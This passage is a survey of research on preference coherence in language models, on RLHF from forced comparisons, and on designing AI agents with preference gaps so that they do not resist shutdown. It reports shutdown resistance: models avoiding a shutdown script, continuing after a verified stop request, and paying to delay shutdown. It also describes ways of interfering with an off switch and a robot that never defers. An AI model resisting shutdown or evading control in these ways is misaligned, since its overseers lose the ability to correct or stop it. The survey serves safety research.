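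They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. This should not have changed the odds of choosing the first over the second, but in most models it did. On a scale where 1 means unchanged odds and 0.5 means the odds changed threefold, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. Such a change is a form of menu-dependence, but milder than a violation of Sen's condition alpha, because a model could still favour the same portfolio.

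### One ranking, several or none

When a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, it may have one ranking and make random errors, switch between several rankings, or have no ranking. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tried to distinguish these explanations and seem to disagree.

In September, Chawla and colleagues reported on seven open-weight models that compared 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They used strong stochastic transitivity to test whether one set of scores with random noise could explain the answers. In nearly every case such scores could not, even when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

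This result doesn't rule out the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that version lets the noise differ between options, while Chawla and colleagues assume it is equally large for all of them. Suppose option A's score averages 2 with a standard deviation of 10, while B's is always 1 and C's is always 0. Then A beats B 54 per cent of the time, B always beats C, and A beats C only 58 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C every time, so it fails even though each option has a fixed average score.

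Chawla and colleagues then fitted up to five lists of Bradley-Terry scores to each model's answers, with some choices made at random. In most cases this mixture predicted comparisons not used in the fitting at least as well as a single list did, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The researchers describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", in which each ranking may express a coherent outlook. One ranking, which favored sparing children and pregnant women, was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, but its answers about the jokes required about three.

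A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values, though. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers attribute the difference to confusion about particular facts.

In November, Wasson and colleagues reported on a test of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning off. For each choice, a model read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and judged which act was worse. Each described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Comparing every pair of principles takes 21 choices. The researchers repeated these at six levels of severity and with each pair of descriptions in both orders, which made 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets altogether.

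In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that it favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. That is far better than chance, since tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, fitted a ranking that the model followed at least 90 per cent of the time in every pair. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings, with five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, three from Grok, and none from Gemini or Llama.

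No model appears in both studies, and the methods differ in other ways:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | 50 jokes, people, cities or isotopes | Seven moral principles |
| Evidence | Repeated answers, pooled over four wordings and both orders | Probability of each answer, with each order kept separate |
| Question tested | Does a mixture predict better than one ranking? | Is there any mixture that fits? |

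The last difference explains much of the apparent conflict, because a mixture can predict a model's answers better than a single ranking and still fit them badly. Chawla and colleagues' lists of scores are a special case of the mixtures that Wasson and colleagues tested, so any answers the lists described exactly would also pass Wasson and colleagues' test. Chawla and colleagues didn't check for an exact fit.

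### What averaging can create

Pooling may explain some of the remaining difference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single weak ranking and a mixture. Those four models' rankings were almost the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini was one of the four, although none of its 12 separate sets had fitted a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

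Suppose, for example, that a model compares three wrongs, A, B and C, first in one order and then in the other.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Reversed order | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With the options in the first order, the model favours A over B, B over C and C over A, and reversing the order reverses the cycle. No mixture of rankings fits either set of choices. Averaged over both orders, however, the choices suggest a moderate preference for A over B over C and satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

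Averaging over both orders can also recover a ranking that position effects have hidden. Suppose C is worth 16 points to a model, B 8 and A 0, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 10. If A is listed before B and C, and B before C, the model will choose A over B (10 to 8), B over C (18 to 16) and C over A (16 to 10). These choices form a cycle, but averaging cancels the bonus and restores the true ranking of C, B, A. Buchanan and Foster's correction assumes that position effects work this way.

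Wasson and colleagues think that averaging created the overall ranking they saw. They have good evidence that position effects were large, because reversing the options changed the ranking, or which choices formed cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, reversing them moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. A fixed advantage for one position could cause some of these changes. It can't account for differences between the six levels of severity, which used different descriptions, and the overall average also combines results from those levels. The shared ranking may also partly reflect the choice of descriptions, since people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level.

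A user receives one answer to one version of a question, so someone who asks Grok which of two wrongs is worse can't rely on a ranking that appears only after 12 sets of answers have been averaged.

### Coherence as a training target

Andrews proposes using theorems from economics to measure such inconsistencies and, if developers want, to train models to avoid them. Training usually needs people to label good answers, but checking GARP needs only the model's own choices. By Afriat's theorem, if those choices satisfy GARP, they are consistent with utility maximisation.

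A developer would give the model a role, such as a household shopper, generate many budgets for it to choose from, and penalise the model by one minus its efficiency index. The index can miss a violation when two bundles cost exactly the same, but Andrews proves that, under mild conditions, drawing prices at random makes such ties practically impossible. Developers could also describe the same budget in several ways, which would penalise a model whose choices changed with the wording.

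A similar test applies to probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 50 per cent chance, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both would cost $1.10 and always return $1. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every sure loss of this kind exactly when it obeys the laws of probability, so the size of the loss can serve as a penalty for breaking those laws. A third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, gives a test of whether someone's investments fit one set of probabilities and one utility function. Andrews knows of no study that has applied it to language models.

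Andrews warns that a model could pass every test and still have a terrible utility function. Mazeika and colleagues found cases where models valued AI systems above people. Making those preferences more consistent wouldn't improve them, so developers must get a model's aims from another source. Mazeika and colleagues trained one model to match the values of a citizens' assembly, and Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion.

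The choice of theorem also affects which preferences the training penalizes. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. A penalty based on Echenique and Saito's theorem would train that caution away, though Andrews notes that some people would want an AI system to have it. Even the GARP penalty could punish a model for having preferential gaps. Andrews's paper contains proofs but no training experiments, so it doesn't show whether a model trained this way would be consistent in kinds of choices it wasn't trained on.

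### What forced choice hides

None of these studies can show whether a model has preferential gaps, although three of them report a measure of completeness. A model might be unable to rank a job in Leeds against one in Bristol and always pick whichever comes first. Mazeika and colleagues, who treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, would combine both orders and record a 50 per cent preference, which looks like indifference. Tak and colleagues would record a violation of completeness, but they would do the same for a model that was indifferent and broke ties by position. Buchanan and Foster would give the first model a perfect score, because they measure how much probability a model gives to the permitted letters.

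Gaps could also explain some of the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found. They infer that a model is intransitive if it chooses A over B, an improved A over A, and B over the improved A. But the job applicant with a gap could make the same choices. To distinguish gaps from intransitive preferences, researchers would need to let models decline to choose and then apply the small-improvement test.

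Chawla and colleagues report that models often refused to choose in difficult ethical cases or said they were picking at random, and their statistical model treats such choices as coin tosses. A refusal might instead come from a gap in the model's preferences, or from training that teaches models to avoid taking sides. The wording of the question can also prevent refusals from showing up at all. Wasson and colleagues told models to reply with only a number, and Gemini never gave answers such as "Both" or "Neither" a probability above 0.074 per cent.

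Methods that use the probability of a model's first token also exclude many of the systems people use. They can't capture answers a model reaches after reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide those probabilities. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models in December 2026.

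## Learning human values from forced comparisons

Researchers study language models' preferences by making the models choose between two options. Developers ask people to make the same kind of choice, and use the answers to teach models what people value.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two answers written by a language model, and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers favour such comparisons because they are simple to collect, though two reasonable raters may disagree. The developers use the choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

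Developers generally fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the gap between two scores. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would therefore not change any predictions. The scores are unreliable for answers unlike those the raters saw. If every rejected answer was obviously bad, the reward model may learn to favour a certain format without learning to detect subtle falsehoods.

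Training a reward model on forced comparisons assumes completeness, because the rater has to pick an answer and any two of the model's scores can be compared. It also assumes transitivity, because scores can't form a cycle even if the raters' choices do.

The method also puts different values on a common scale. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how a rater may consider helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, then compress them into one choice. A ranking alone wouldn't require a common scale, as the filmgoer choosing her seat showed. But RLHF trains the language model to get the highest average score, so more politeness in some answers can make up for less accuracy in others. This treats the scores like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, although the distances between scores come from how consistently raters chose, not from anyone's attitude to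 gambles.

### A hundred raters split evenly

Suppose a woman whose father has cancer asks a chatbot what to expect. Answer A gives the survival figures. Answer B leaves them out and suggests how to talk to her father and his doctor. Of 100 raters, 50 choose A and 50 choose B.

| Why the raters split | What the chatbot should probably do |
|---|---|
| Every rater is indifferent | Give either answer |
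| Every rater has a preferential gap and picks arbitrarily | Explain what each approach offers, without steering her |
| Half prefer A and half prefer B | Ask whether she wants the figures |

The Bradley-Terry formula gives A and B equal scores in all three cases, so training rewards both answers equally. Raters might prefer a third answer that asks the woman what she wants to know, but they can choose it only if someone included it in the comparisons.

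A+ is A with a helpline number added. Everybody prefers A+ to A, but the improvement is too small to outweigh a firm preference for B over A.

| | A+ or A? | A+ or B? | A or B, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | All choose A+ | All choose A+ | Many raters switch |
| Gaps | All choose A+ | Still about 50–50 | Many raters switch |
| Disagreement | All choose A+ | Still 50–50 | Nobody switches |

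The improvement distinguishes indifference from the other two explanations. Repeating the original question then distinguishes gaps from disagreement, as long as the raters' tastes stay fixed and raters with gaps don't choose by habit, such as always taking the first answer.

If each answer gets a single score, no set of scores fits the choices that result from gaps or disagreement. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores predict that 68 raters will choose A+ over B and 32 will choose A over B, but the actual number is 50 in each case. Training on these scores would push the chatbot towards giving the figures and the helpline number, although the raters were evenly split between that answer and B.

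Common ways of handling data discard some of the information needed to tell these cases apart. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for each side, so 100 ties look the same as 50 votes for each side. The main analysis in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) leaves ties out. Yet on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the median tie rate between closely matched models was 21.1 per cent.

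Disagreement is common too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. Experts and crowdworkers also differed substantially on individual comparisons, but they ranked the six models in the same order overall, so the disagreement was not visible in the rankings.

### Four criticisms and a proposal

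In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticise what they call the preferentist approach, a cluster of four assumptions:

1. People approximately maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents, including advanced AI systems, maximise expected utility.
3. Aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
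4. Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

They dispute the claim that people approximately maximise utility, arguing that people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones and that a utility function can't represent preferential gaps. They also think people construct preferences from values such as honesty or beauty, so we may not be able to predict from a list of someone's preferences how she would judge a new case. In their own model, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then tries to weigh the values against one another, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides.

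They draw largely on Thornley, Petersen and Bales to argue against expected utility as a standard of rationality, and add that the theory constrains how preferences fit together but doesn't explain which preferences are acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying one person's preferences is a poor target for an AI system because preferences change. Someone may adapt to oppression or become addicted, and a system trained to satisfy preferences might manipulate people into having ones that are easier to satisfy. But they don't reject reward models altogether. A single score can work well for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

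Combining many people's preferences raises a further problem, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. If 60 raters find a joke mildly funny and 40 find it degrading, the joke wins by 60 votes to 40. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from among the people an answer could harm most, or, when disagreement is severe, following whoever objects most strongly.

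"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. The paper argues that RLHF already does something like this, because raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, not whether they would personally enjoy it. On this view, a good assistant helps someone facing a hard choice make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.

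Wang replies that norms for a role can leave options unranked too. An assistant should be honest and kind, but these norms don't settle whether to give the woman her father's survival figures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that a good assistant leaves such decisions to the user. That works for a chatbot, but a self-driving car that must swerve left or right has no time to ask.

*Position* (2026) objects that negotiation may endorse bad values if the people negotiating hold them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that it could also worsen inequality, because some communities are better equipped to take part. These are serious problems, but RLHF has them too, since a pool of raters can also be prejudiced or unrepresentative.

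### When a forced answer looks like a mistake

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that forced comparisons might also make an AI system less likely to accept human supervision. They study an "assistance game" that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. A robot tries to maximise a woman's utility, which it can learn about only from her choices. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

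Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action would raise her utility by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance that it would lower it by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she always knows what is best for her, deferring is worth 6, because she allows the action only when it helps. But if she chooses wrongly 45 per cent of the time, deferring is worth only 1.5, and the robot does better to act at once.

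A robot that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to her, and loses if she might make a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove a version of this result for robots that learn from comparisons. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 comparisons. When it kept a single best estimate of the person's utility function, with no measure of uncertainty, it never deferred.

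A person with preferential gaps can seem to make mistakes when she makes none. If the job applicant who couldn't rank jobs A and B has to choose, she may take a weighted average of her two utility functions. With the scores given earlier, she will choose A if the weight on u₁ is more than 5/7 and B if less. If the weight varies a little around 5/7, she will sometimes choose A and sometimes B. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under a similar model, her choices look approximately like those of someone who has a single utility function and makes random errors. A robot that is sure of that function will then never defer to her.

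Such cases may be common. Li cites a study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

Benavoli and colleagues call the current way of collecting preference data "flawed from the start". They would let people say they can't rank two options, and have the robot learn several utility functions. They prove that if the person is rational, no alternative available to the robot beats deferring to that person on every one of these functions. The proof assumes that the person keeps things as they are unless the proposed action is better.

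However, the result doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer. When the utility functions disagree about an action, deferring may not be better than acting at once either. A robot that learns from forced answers may also still defer if it remains uncertain about her utility. Letting people express gaps in their preferences removes one reason for an AI system to overrule them, but the system also needs to account for how uncertain it is about what they want.

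Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person telling the robot to shut down. If obeying is worth 100 units of utility and each completed task is worth 1, the robot will disobey when obeying would leave more than 100 tasks undone. The researchers would therefore give the command priority over any number of tasks, as the filmgoer gave rows priority over columns. They acknowledge that this approach is harder to apply to other rules. A robot that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

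### Training without a single score

Other researchers have kept forced comparisons but dropped transitivity. Even when each rater ranks answers consistently, the majority's preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores for individual answers can represent. A general preference relation can represent the cycle because it assigns a number to each pair of answers, much like the function that Aguiar and colleagues fitted to shoppers' purchases.

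When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer for the language model to learn. In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed treating training as a game in which two models each try to write the answer raters would prefer. The aim is to find a strategy that no other strategy beats more than half the time. If three answers beat one another in a circle by equal margins, as in rock-paper-scissors, that strategy gives each answer a third of the time. Some later methods work toward this goal by comparing a model's own answers with one another and making the winners more likely.

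Early models of this kind were slow, because ranking 100 answers could require comparing all 4,950 pairs. The General Preference Model avoids this by representing each answer with a short list of numbers and calculating every comparison from those lists. However, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that with lists of any fixed length, some cycles leave no way to represent an answer that beats everything in the cycle. They propose a hybrid:

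s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y).

A positive s means that raters tend to prefer x to y. Here r is an ordinary score, while c depends on the pair and can form cycles. Because c has an upper limit, an answer with a high enough score still beats all the others.

The gains so far are small. Compared with single scores, the hybrid raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick out good answers, from 55.9 to 57.6 per cent for a model built on Gemma 2B and from 70.1 to 71.0 per cent for one built on Llama 3.1 8B. The difference was larger when Huang and colleagues used the Gemma versions to train a language model. With the hybrid and a new training schedule, the language model won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts and an AI judge, compared with 40.9 per cent with single scores and the older schedule.

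These results don't establish that human preferences are cyclical. In a check on the Gemma version, the part of the model meant to capture cycles also seemed to pick up some ordinary ranking information, so the improvement may come partly from the model's greater flexibility. The method also has drawbacks. The Llama hybrid did worse than single scores on mathematics, at 60.1 per cent against 64.5, and training with the General Preference Model tends to produce longer answers. Huang and colleagues found that the best balance between scores and cycles may differ from one model to another.

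Allowing cycles doesn't help with preferential gaps. A general preference relation still predicts a 50–50 split whether the woman's raters are indifferent, unable to rank the answers or divided into two camps. Benavoli and colleagues' method can represent a gap because it lets people keep both options instead of choosing one. In a small simulation, it used 100 such choices among 60 options to recover two hidden utility functions, up to changes that don't affect the choices. Using it to train a chatbot would require raters who could distinguish answers they can't rank from answers they find equally good, and Wang doubts enough people could do this reliably.

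## AI agents designed with gaps in their preferences

Benavoli and colleagues want AI systems to learn about the gaps in people's preferences. Other researchers have proposed giving AI systems gaps in their own preferences, to stop them from resisting shutdown or to help them recognise decisions they shouldn't make alone.

### Why an agent would interfere with its off switch

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design a capable agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose the agent expects a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button if it does nothing. It can lower the chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90. Thornley proves that if it prefers the outcome with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and if it has the opposite preference,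 it will reliably try to cause it. The proof makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It looks at least one step ahead and takes its own next choice into account.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what else happens.
- It doesn't care how probability is split between things it is indifferent between.
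- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

The last assumption matters most to the argument, because preventing the button press raises the chance of the preferred outcome from 50 to 90 per cent. The other assumptions ensure that nothing else about the three actions matters to the agent.

Completeness first enters in a second theorem, about how often an agent will have a preference that makes it interfere with its shutdown. Imagine an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts and shuts down either early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the time of shutdown is the same. Matching each early outcome with each late one gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are also complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. For example, if it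 is indifferent between 3 facts early and 2 facts late, it must prefer 3 late to 3 early.

Interfering with shutdown usually takes effort that the agent could have spent on its goals, but Thornley's third theorem implies that a patient agent will sometimes do it anyway. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and an extra day without discoveries makes no difference to it. It will then give up today's 50 facts to avoid shutting down before it can find tomorrow's 101.

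Developers could try training the agent to dislike interfering, which would violate the third assumption. Thornley doubts they could rely on this. A powerful agent could mislead the people near the button, build a decoy or recruit another agent to block the button. Developers who penalised every trick they thought of wouldn't know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to interfering or had only learned to avoid those tricks. They also wouldn't know whether the aversion would hold when the agent had an unusually tempting opportunity to interfere.

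### Caring only about histories of the same length

Thornley's remedy is to give up completeness. His agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, meaning histories in which it shuts down after the same number of steps. It prefers 4 facts early to 3 facts early, but it has a preferential gap between any early shutdown and any late one. A large enough raise would close the job applicant's gap between Leeds and Bristol, whereas no number of facts closes this one. (The agent can avoid money pumps by following the Caprice Rule.)

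A competent agent would rarely be certain how long it was going to run, so its real choices are between lotteries over different lengths. Thornley wants it to be neutral about length, which means that it never accepts a worse result at some length, with no better result at any other, just to change how likely each length is. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a group that includes Thornley, tested this with choices like the following, in which an AI system has to write a legal brief:

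| | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% chance, brief scores 3 | 35% chance, brief scores 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend time on a script that delays shutdown | 25% chance, brief scores 1 | 75% chance, brief scores 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score writes the script. A neutral agent compares the two rows one column at a time. Because the script makes the brief worse in both columns, the neutral agent does not write it and does not interfere with shutdown.

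The argument for neutrality assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change its chances of getting things it has no preference between. If a coin toss will decide whether the job applicant goes to Leeds or Bristol, she presumably won't accept a lower salary in both cities to bias the coin towards Leeds.

This assumption is stronger than it looks, because it conflicts with independence. Suppose the agent values lotteries between histories of the same length by their average score. We can rewrite both rows of the table so that they share a 25 per cent chance of a short history scoring 1 and a 35 per cent chance of a long history scoring 9. The remaining 40 per cent goes to a short history scoring 4.25 in the first row and a long one scoring 5.25 in the second. By independence, the agent should prefer the first row only if it prefers the short history scoring 4.25 to the long one scoring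 5.25, but it has no preference between those two. An agent with several utility functions satisfies independence, so it would have a gap between the two rows and might write the script.

Gaps alone therefore don't produce neutrality. Thornley can accept the conflict because he is asking how people should want artificial agents to behave, not what rationality requires. But training then has to produce neutrality as well as gaps.

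### Training an agent to pick a length at random

For training purposes, Thornley and his colleagues say that an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. An agent shuts down after a set number of moves unless it steps on a square that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times, and its reward in round i is

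λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collected, m is the most it could have collected in a round of that length, n is how many earlier rounds had that length, and k is the number of possible lengths. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths and the first two rounds were short, then collecting the most possible in the third round earns 0.9 if that round is short and about 1.11 if it is long. The agent can't remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate. It does best by picking a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

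Cullen and colleagues used this reward, called DReST, to train neural networks with two standard algorithms. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing each of two lengths half the time. On new grids, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, and agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time. The DReST agents collected 74 per cent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better than the DReST agents on the training grids, so the randomness may have prevented overfitting.

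The researchers also fine-tuned language models to choose when to shut down and how much effort to put into a task. In October 2026 they revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* after finding that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier language-model results. They repeated the experiment with larger models, randomized the order of the options, and had the models reason before each answer. The table compares models trained with an ordinary reward and with DReST. The last two columns show the percentage of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown, in choices like the one about the legal brief.

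| Model | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST | Paid, ordinary | Paid, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86.1 | 66.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94.4 | 75.4 |

The models learned to randomise very well. The researchers sampled only eight answers per question, so even choosing by fair coin toss would have scored about 0.90. The models also almost always chose the better of two results at the same length. But a neutral agent should never make sacrifices to influence shutdown, yet these models did so in about two-thirds of cases or more. When doing so raised the average score only slightly, the rates fell further, to between 45 and 73 per cent.

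General randomness doesn't explain the drop, because the DReST models chose to influence shutdown only 3 to 8 per cent of the time when doing so would have lowered the average score as well as the score at each length. Training on one kind of question therefore had some effect on another, as Thornley's theory predicts. The effect was far too small to rely on, and the models were only answering hypothetical questions about shutdown.

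### Whether the problem needs this solution

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's theorems don't show that dangerous AI systems would be hard to switch off. He compares an AI system to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. The dog has one preference in general and another when his owner objects.

Thorstad changes Thornley's set-up so that people can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request is evidence that carrying on would have bad results, and it becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about what people want won't be indifferent between honouring a request and defying it, so it violates the third assumption. Thorstad grants that AI systems may not always do what we want, but he thinks that is very different from causing a catastrophe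 after people have emphatically told them to stop.

The theorem still applies to whatever the agent prefers after hearing the request. If it still prefers to keep running and doesn't mind defying people, it will try to stop them from pressing the shutdown button. The disagreement is about how likely training is to produce such an agent. A request also won't persuade an agent that is already certain it knows best, like the robot that never deferred in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations. Thornley's design is meant to guard against cases where training has given an agent the wrong goals, so Thorstad's well-meaning agent doesn't show that the safeguard is unnecessary.

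The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of 13 models, working through a list of maths problems, avoided a shutdown script 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to comply. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven newer models during software tasks and let them check whether a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Without the check, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on one set rose from 0 to 23 per cent, so doubt about who is asking may explain much of the resistance. But some models verified the request and still carried on, citing unfinished work.

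Thorstad also objects that neutrality makes agents perform worse at their tasks. Suppose the best short game on a grid yields 1 coin and the best long game yields 99. An ordinary agent learns to delay shutdown and collects 99. A perfectly neutral agent in Cullen and colleagues' sense plays each length half the time and averages 50. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues score an agent only against the best result at the length it chose. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

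Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They answer that scoring agents by total coins would reward a preference for longer histories, which they want to avoid. They also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in practice. In real tasks, an agent that can't be sure when it will shut down doesn't need to choose randomly between longer and shorter histories. It can act as if nothing it does affects when it shuts down, and do the task as well as it can on that assumption. They have not yet tested this experimentally.

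This reply removes the loss from random choice, but not all of the loss Thorstad describes. The neutral agent still turns down the script that would have raised the average score of its brief. If a computer crash counts as shutdown, the agent also won't spend effort preventing one, even when its user would want it to. How much this matters depends on how often a useful agent has to look after itself.

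Neutrality also doesn't rule out interference that the agent can carry out without giving anything up. Thornley conceded, in reply to a reader's question about *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, that a neutral agent might create other agents that resist shutdown if this served its goals well enough at every length.

### Recognising a hard choice

An AI system could also treat a gap in its preferences as a signal to hand the decision to someone else. The philosopher Bryce Goodman argued in 2021 that hard choices place a "hard limit" on decision-making AI. Ruth Chang, who thinks options in hard choices are on a par, wrote in 2024 that current AI designs do not allow for such choices, and recommended keeping a human in the loop.

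Wang agrees there is a problem but criticises Goodman and Chang for not saying which kinds of AI they mean or what goes wrong when a system misses a hard choice. People have long used ordinary software to make decisions without requiring it to recognise hard ones. Wang also doubts that a theory about responding to reasons applies to systems that may not respond to reasons. He complains that neither Goodman nor Chang offers a constructive proposal, which is a little unfair to Chang. His better objection to her is that a person won't always have time to step in.

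Wang attributes the problem to optimisation. The software that steers a self-driving car typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one weighted score and picks the path with the best score. Any two paths have either different scores or the same score, so the software can represent a preference or a tie but not a gap. Another method lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. That removes clearly inferior options, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ones are tied, impossible to rank or easy to rank. We can't detect a gap by checking how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answers either, because ties and uncertainty also spread it.

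Wang suggests giving the system several reward models with different weights, much like the job applicant's several utility functions. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's use of several permissible rankings. The system registers a preference or a tie only when all the models rank the options the same way. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice.

His example is a choice between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 9. A cheaper hotel would raise Lisbon's price score to 8.5.

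| Weight on architecture | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon with the cheaper hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.2 | 7.45 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.75 |

The three models rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently, so the system reports a hard choice. All three rank Lisbon with the cheaper hotel above Lisbon without it, but they still differ on whether the improved Lisbon trip ranks above Barcelona. The design therefore passes the small-improvement test. If Lisbon's price score rose to 10, all three would rank Lisbon above Barcelona.

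The design works less well for a traveller who always gives architecture a weight of exactly three-sevenths. She is indifferent between the cities, so she would choose the one with the cheaper hotel. The system would still report a hard choice, because its models use other weights. Models with different weights on two objectives can all report a tie only if the options score the same on both. For the system to recognise her indifference, every model would have to use her weight. If we removed the 50 per cent model instead, the system would confidently recommend Lisbon.

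The system therefore detects gaps only if someone has given it the right range of weights. A developer who doesn't know the exact weight a traveller applies might include the same three models as guesses, and the system would give the same warning. Wang distinguishes his proposal from methods for handling uncertainty by stipulating that no single set of weights is correct, but the calculation can't show whether that is true of a particular user. He presents the design as a conceptual sketch and hasn't built it.

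### Changing one's own aims

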